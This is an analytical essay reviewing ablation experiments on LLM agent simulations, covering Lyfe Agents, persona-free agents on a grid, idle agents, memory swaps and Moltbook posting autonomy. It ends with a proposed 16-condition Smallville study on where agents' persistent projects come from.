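Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023), in *Lyfe Agents*, reran their simulation without some of its components. In their 3D town, Francesco has murdered his business rival Ahmed. Dmitri saw Francesco run away with a bloody knife, but his word is open to doubt because he was Ahmed's rival in love. Francesco denies everything, and friends such as Marta may defend him. The researchers measured how often the police officer named Francesco as the main suspect after the agents had talked for 15 minutes. With all components in place, the officer did so more than 60% of the time, even in the hardest version with nine agents.

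One study removed three components in turn. The first commits an agent to a general action, such as talking, until a time limit or repetition ends it. Agents without this component did no better, and each step cost considerably more. The second keeps a running summary of recent events that emphasizes whatever is new or relevant to the agent's goal, and the third is a memory that condenses similar entries and deletes near-duplicates. Removing either of these made the officer agent much less successful. Every version still had a language model and a searchable store of memories.

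This evidence is stronger than the Smallville interviews because it measures what a group of agents achieved. It also supports the idea that agents keep an aim only while the program keeps restating it. Kaiya and colleagues observed that without the running summary, agents frequently forgot what they were doing. A searchable memory was not enough to prevent this, as Tom Moreno's lapse over the party had already suggested.

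But the designers had put the murder in the agents' memories and written their background stories, so the experiment shows which components help an agent carry out an investigation and can't show whether an agent would start one on its own. The runs in which Altera removed social awareness from its Minecraft villagers come closer to testing that, since nobody had assigned those villagers an occupation.

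### Ten identical agents and a treasure

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) removed the personas in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten ran on Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, with no personality, no initial memory and no task. They differed only in ID number and position. At each of 100 steps, every agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation, and either moved one square or stayed put.

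After the first step, agent 0's summary included a statement that the agent had no specific goal. References to things that did not exist then began to appear in the messages.

| Step | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 0 uses the hashtags "#cooperation" and "#competition", and agent 1 soon copies them |
| 4 | Agent 2 mentions a nearby cave system |
| 10 | Agent 0 suggests finding "the hidden treasure or secret" |
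| 16 | Agent 0 sees a pattern in the trees, "almost like a map" |
| 100 | Agent 0's summary describes an alliance of ten agents hunting for the treasure, with votes, rotating leaders and regular check-ins |

The agents started this treasure hunt without a persona, seeded intention, planning module or narrator suggesting it, which makes it a stronger example of a self-initiated project than anything in Smallville. It lasted for 90 steps because each summary went into the next prompt and the agents kept mentioning the treasure to one another.

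The treasure hunt also looks very much like a story. Strangers meeting in an unknown field and finding a map in the trees is a familiar adventure plot, and nothing in the field could have suggested it. The hunt seems to have taken place only in the agents' messages. Agents tended to move up and to the right in all conditions, and Takata and colleagues don't report that the search changed where any of them went. The detailed account describes one run, so it is unclear how often a treasure would come up in others.

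The researchers also gave the agents a Myers-Briggs test, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start nine of the ten agents had the same type, and after 100 steps the agents had five different types. This is weaker evidence of individuality than it seems, because the agents' initial answers were close to an even split on three of the four scales, so a few changed answers could move an agent to another type.

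Takata and colleagues varied how far messages travelled to test whether contact between agents mattered, and ran each setting ten times. When no messages arrived, hashtags died out quickly and fewer personality types appeared, which supports the view that interaction makes agents differ. However, some differences appeared even in isolation, and the most common type was the same in every setting, which suggests that the model has built-in tendencies.

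### Eighteen agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the agents had a memory but no task. The experiment ran six models from 2025 three times each, with ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent could read and write its memory and message a human operator, who replied briefly and did not start conversations. The prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want."

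In some runs the agents gave themselves a project and worked on it, in others they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in the rest they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

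One o3 agent decided to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. In the third to fifth cycles it worked out a variant of the computer programs that find short routes by imitating ants' scent trails, adding a "negative pheromone" that repels. It then analysed the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and in the last cycle found four errors by working through the code step by step. Nobody had named the subject of this persistent project. Each stage built on the one before, which was not true of the party decorations in Smallville.

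Every agent had the same prompt and tools, so the table is good evidence that the model largely determines what kind of aim an agent develops when it isn't given one. The models ran at low temperature, which reduces randomness, so three runs of the same model are less independent than they look. However, Grok ran at temperature zero and still behaved differently each time.

The agents still had some instructions. The prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them that they "must proactively choose what to explore". The program also passed each cycle's output to the next through a template for reflecting and planning. All 18 agents fell into a rhythm of reflection and planning, but this is weak evidence of a spontaneous habit because the template prompted both. The choice of ants as a subject is better evidence of spontaneity, because the template does not mention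 them. In one Gemini run, the operator told the agent that the aim was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, which may have encouraged it to investigate itself.

### Exchanging one agent's memory for another's

Researchers can replace a component instead of deleting it. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world of 50 agents that had fixed personas and wrote their own memories. The agents were given no goals, roles or friends, and could communicate through three imitation social-media platforms. The program woke an agent when a notification arrived or after 30 idle minutes. The researchers ran the world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total, on the open model Qwen3.5-122B.

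In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many other agents and then settled on a few regular partners. Pairs that formed in at least four worlds were 1.9 times as common as they would be if only each agent's general sociability mattered. This makes it less surprising that the same five residents came to Isabella's party in all three reruns without alarming news.

To swap memories and personas between agents, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers to personality tests were far from the other agents'. They then gave its memory to ordinary agents that kept their own personas, and its persona to ordinary agents that kept their own memories. Across 20 pairs, either change moved the ordinary agent's answers about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's. Memory had a slightly larger effect than persona.

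The two effects add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. An authoritarian agent's diary reflects its authoritarian persona, so copying the diary also copies much of the persona. This supports the earlier suspicion that Eddy Lin's memories could keep him composing even if the line in his description were removed. A researcher who deleted only that line might wrongly conclude that it had never affected his behavior.

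The result depends on one extreme donor, one world and one model. The tests measured personality, and Alisch and colleagues don't report whether any agent took up a project. They also restarted a world after two agents had swapped memories, and each behaved like the other from its next turn. But the agents had also swapped their recent conversations, so the restart doesn't isolate the effect of the stored memories.

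### Agents on Moltbook without a human prompt

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, offers a rough way to remove the human user. Many of its agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more to look at the site. An owner can also tell an agent to post at any moment. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, separated the two kinds of activity by timing:

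coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours and another after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13. Both average four hours, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.18 for the first and about 1.3 for the second. Li classified accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Of all accounts, 82% had posted too little to classify.

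Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six topics that had made the site famous. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Talk of consciousness, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts that posted irregularly. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" probably came from the site's instruction file, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

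The method is ingenious, but its validation is shaky. Li had no posts whose origin was certain, and an agent that posts only when something interests it would also look irregular. The main check is a security shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that the human-influenced accounts returned first, but writes elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the paper's start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. The percentages are best treated as rough, but the warning about viral posts seems sound.

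Even an account that posts at perfectly regular intervals has instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes the behaviour of Moltbook's agents to files in which their owners set out beliefs, personality and rules for posting. An agent that posts about its religion every four hours without a prompt may be following a line in such a file. Li's term "autonomous" therefore means that nobody asked for the particular post. Its subject could still come from an intention that the owner seeded.

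Wilson and colleagues put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and changed the personality, the model, or the rules and memory. Personality made the largest difference. An agent described as reserved averaged 9 words per contribution and one described as a keen explainer averaged 261, though the researchers had more or less instructed them to differ in this way. Removing memory had a less predictable effect on how many of the site's communities an agent took part in.

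| Agent's rules | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely on its own judgement | 8 | 5 |
| Check every action first | 4 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it forms no habits. That fits the cautious agents, but the free agent explored less without memory. Each condition had only one agent, so the pattern may be due to chance. All 13 agents also followed the same seven steps in every session, including finding three interesting posts and commenting, so they would have looked active with any personality. The agents without a special personality still had OpenClaw's default file, which tells them, "You're becoming someone."

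*Form Without Function* (2026) used changes in the platform's instructions as a natural ablation. Posting volume, spam and upvoting changed with the instructions, so the paper attributes them to the instructions. It attributes the flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and very similar identities to the models, because they persisted. It also reports that an agent's stated identity rarely predicts its behaviour, which seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues. Both findings may be right, since Wilson's team chose four personalities to be as different as possible, and ordinary owners may write much blander ones.

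### Validation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of this kind and found that many rely solely on subjective judgements of believability. In their view, even the most rigorous checks fail to show that a simulation's results are accurate enough for its purpose (operational validity). A 2026 paper makes a related demand in its title, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

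Park and colleagues set out to test believability, so their evaluators measured the right thing. The criticism applies when someone uses their ranking to explain where the party came from. Believability can't distinguish the story view from its rivals, because a system that only continued familiar stories could produce very believable people.

Alisch and colleagues add that most published findings about agent societies come from a single run, citing Smallville and Project Sid as examples, although Altera did run its specialization villages three times each. Even five runs may be too few, since Alisch and colleagues could not detect the recurring pairs with only five worlds.

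### Sixteen versions of Smallville

A direct test would rerun the town with every combination of four components switched on or off. That makes 16 conditions, or 160 runs at ten runs per condition.

| Switch | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | On the first morning, a user tells Isabella to hold a party and Sam to run for mayor, once each | Nobody receives an aim |
| Persona | The original paragraphs, without the party or the candidacy | A name, a home, a workplace and the same neutral sentence for everyone |
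| Memory | Stored experience, retrieval and reflection | Only the persona, the present scene and any plan for today |
| Planner | A new outline each morning, broken into smaller steps | The model chooses the next action each time |

The user gives the seed only once because a line that the program copied into every prompt would persist regardless of the other switches. With the planner on and memory off, the party could stay in the day's plan until bedtime but should be gone by the next morning. With both off, it should vanish almost at once, and Klaus would presumably go back to eating lunch three times.

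Each run would last four game days. Two people who don't know which condition they are reading would read the agents' action logs and count the aims that an agent acted on over at least two days. They would then check whether any text from the designers mentions each aim. The count measures persistent projects, and the check separates seeded projects from self-initiated ones. The study would not use interviews, because the model tends to agree with the interviewer.

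Existing experiments come close to only four of the 16 conditions, and they used different models and worlds.

| | Memory and planner | Memory only | Planner only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed and persona** | Smallville, 2023 | – | – | – |
| **Seed only** | – | – | – | – |
| **Persona only** | – | Alisch and colleagues | – | – |
| **No seed or persona** | *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* | Takata and colleagues | – | – |

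Every run would help to test every switch. To measure the effect of memory, for example, the researchers would compare the 80 runs with memory to the 80 without it. If an event such as the party happens in about half of all runs, a difference of about 16 percentage points between two groups of 80 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Two single conditions of ten runs each would need to differ by about 44 points, so the researchers would need to repeat a condition that gave a surprising result.

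The competing views predict different results.

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The agents' memories and interactions produce projects | With memory on, agents without a seed or persona take up new projects that differ from run to run and follow from what happened to them. With memory off, they don't |
| Persona descriptions supply projects | Eddy composes whenever his paragraph is in the prompt, even with memory off, and stops when it is missing. Few projects appear that no paragraph suggests |
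| The planning module supplies persistence | With the planner off, agents change activity from hour to hour and few projects last an afternoon, even with memory on |
| The model continues familiar stories | Without a seed or persona, agents still start projects, and the same few familiar ones recur. Someone may give a Valentine's party simply because the date is February 13th |

If none of these views adds much to the designers' own text, the party and the candidacy should appear in many of the 80 seeded runs and almost never in the others. Memory might instead matter a great deal when there is a seed to remember and hardly at all when there isn't, and an average over all 160 runs would hide this difference. The researchers should therefore also compare memory on and off within the seeded runs alone. With 40 runs on each side, they could detect a difference of about 22 points.

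The design has no switch for built-in needs or for a narrator, because Smallville had neither. It also uses one language model throughout, although the model may matter more than any switch, judging by the runs without a task. Repeating everything with a second model would take another 160 runs. A team that can do only part of this should start with the 40 runs that have neither seed nor persona, and do those on both models.
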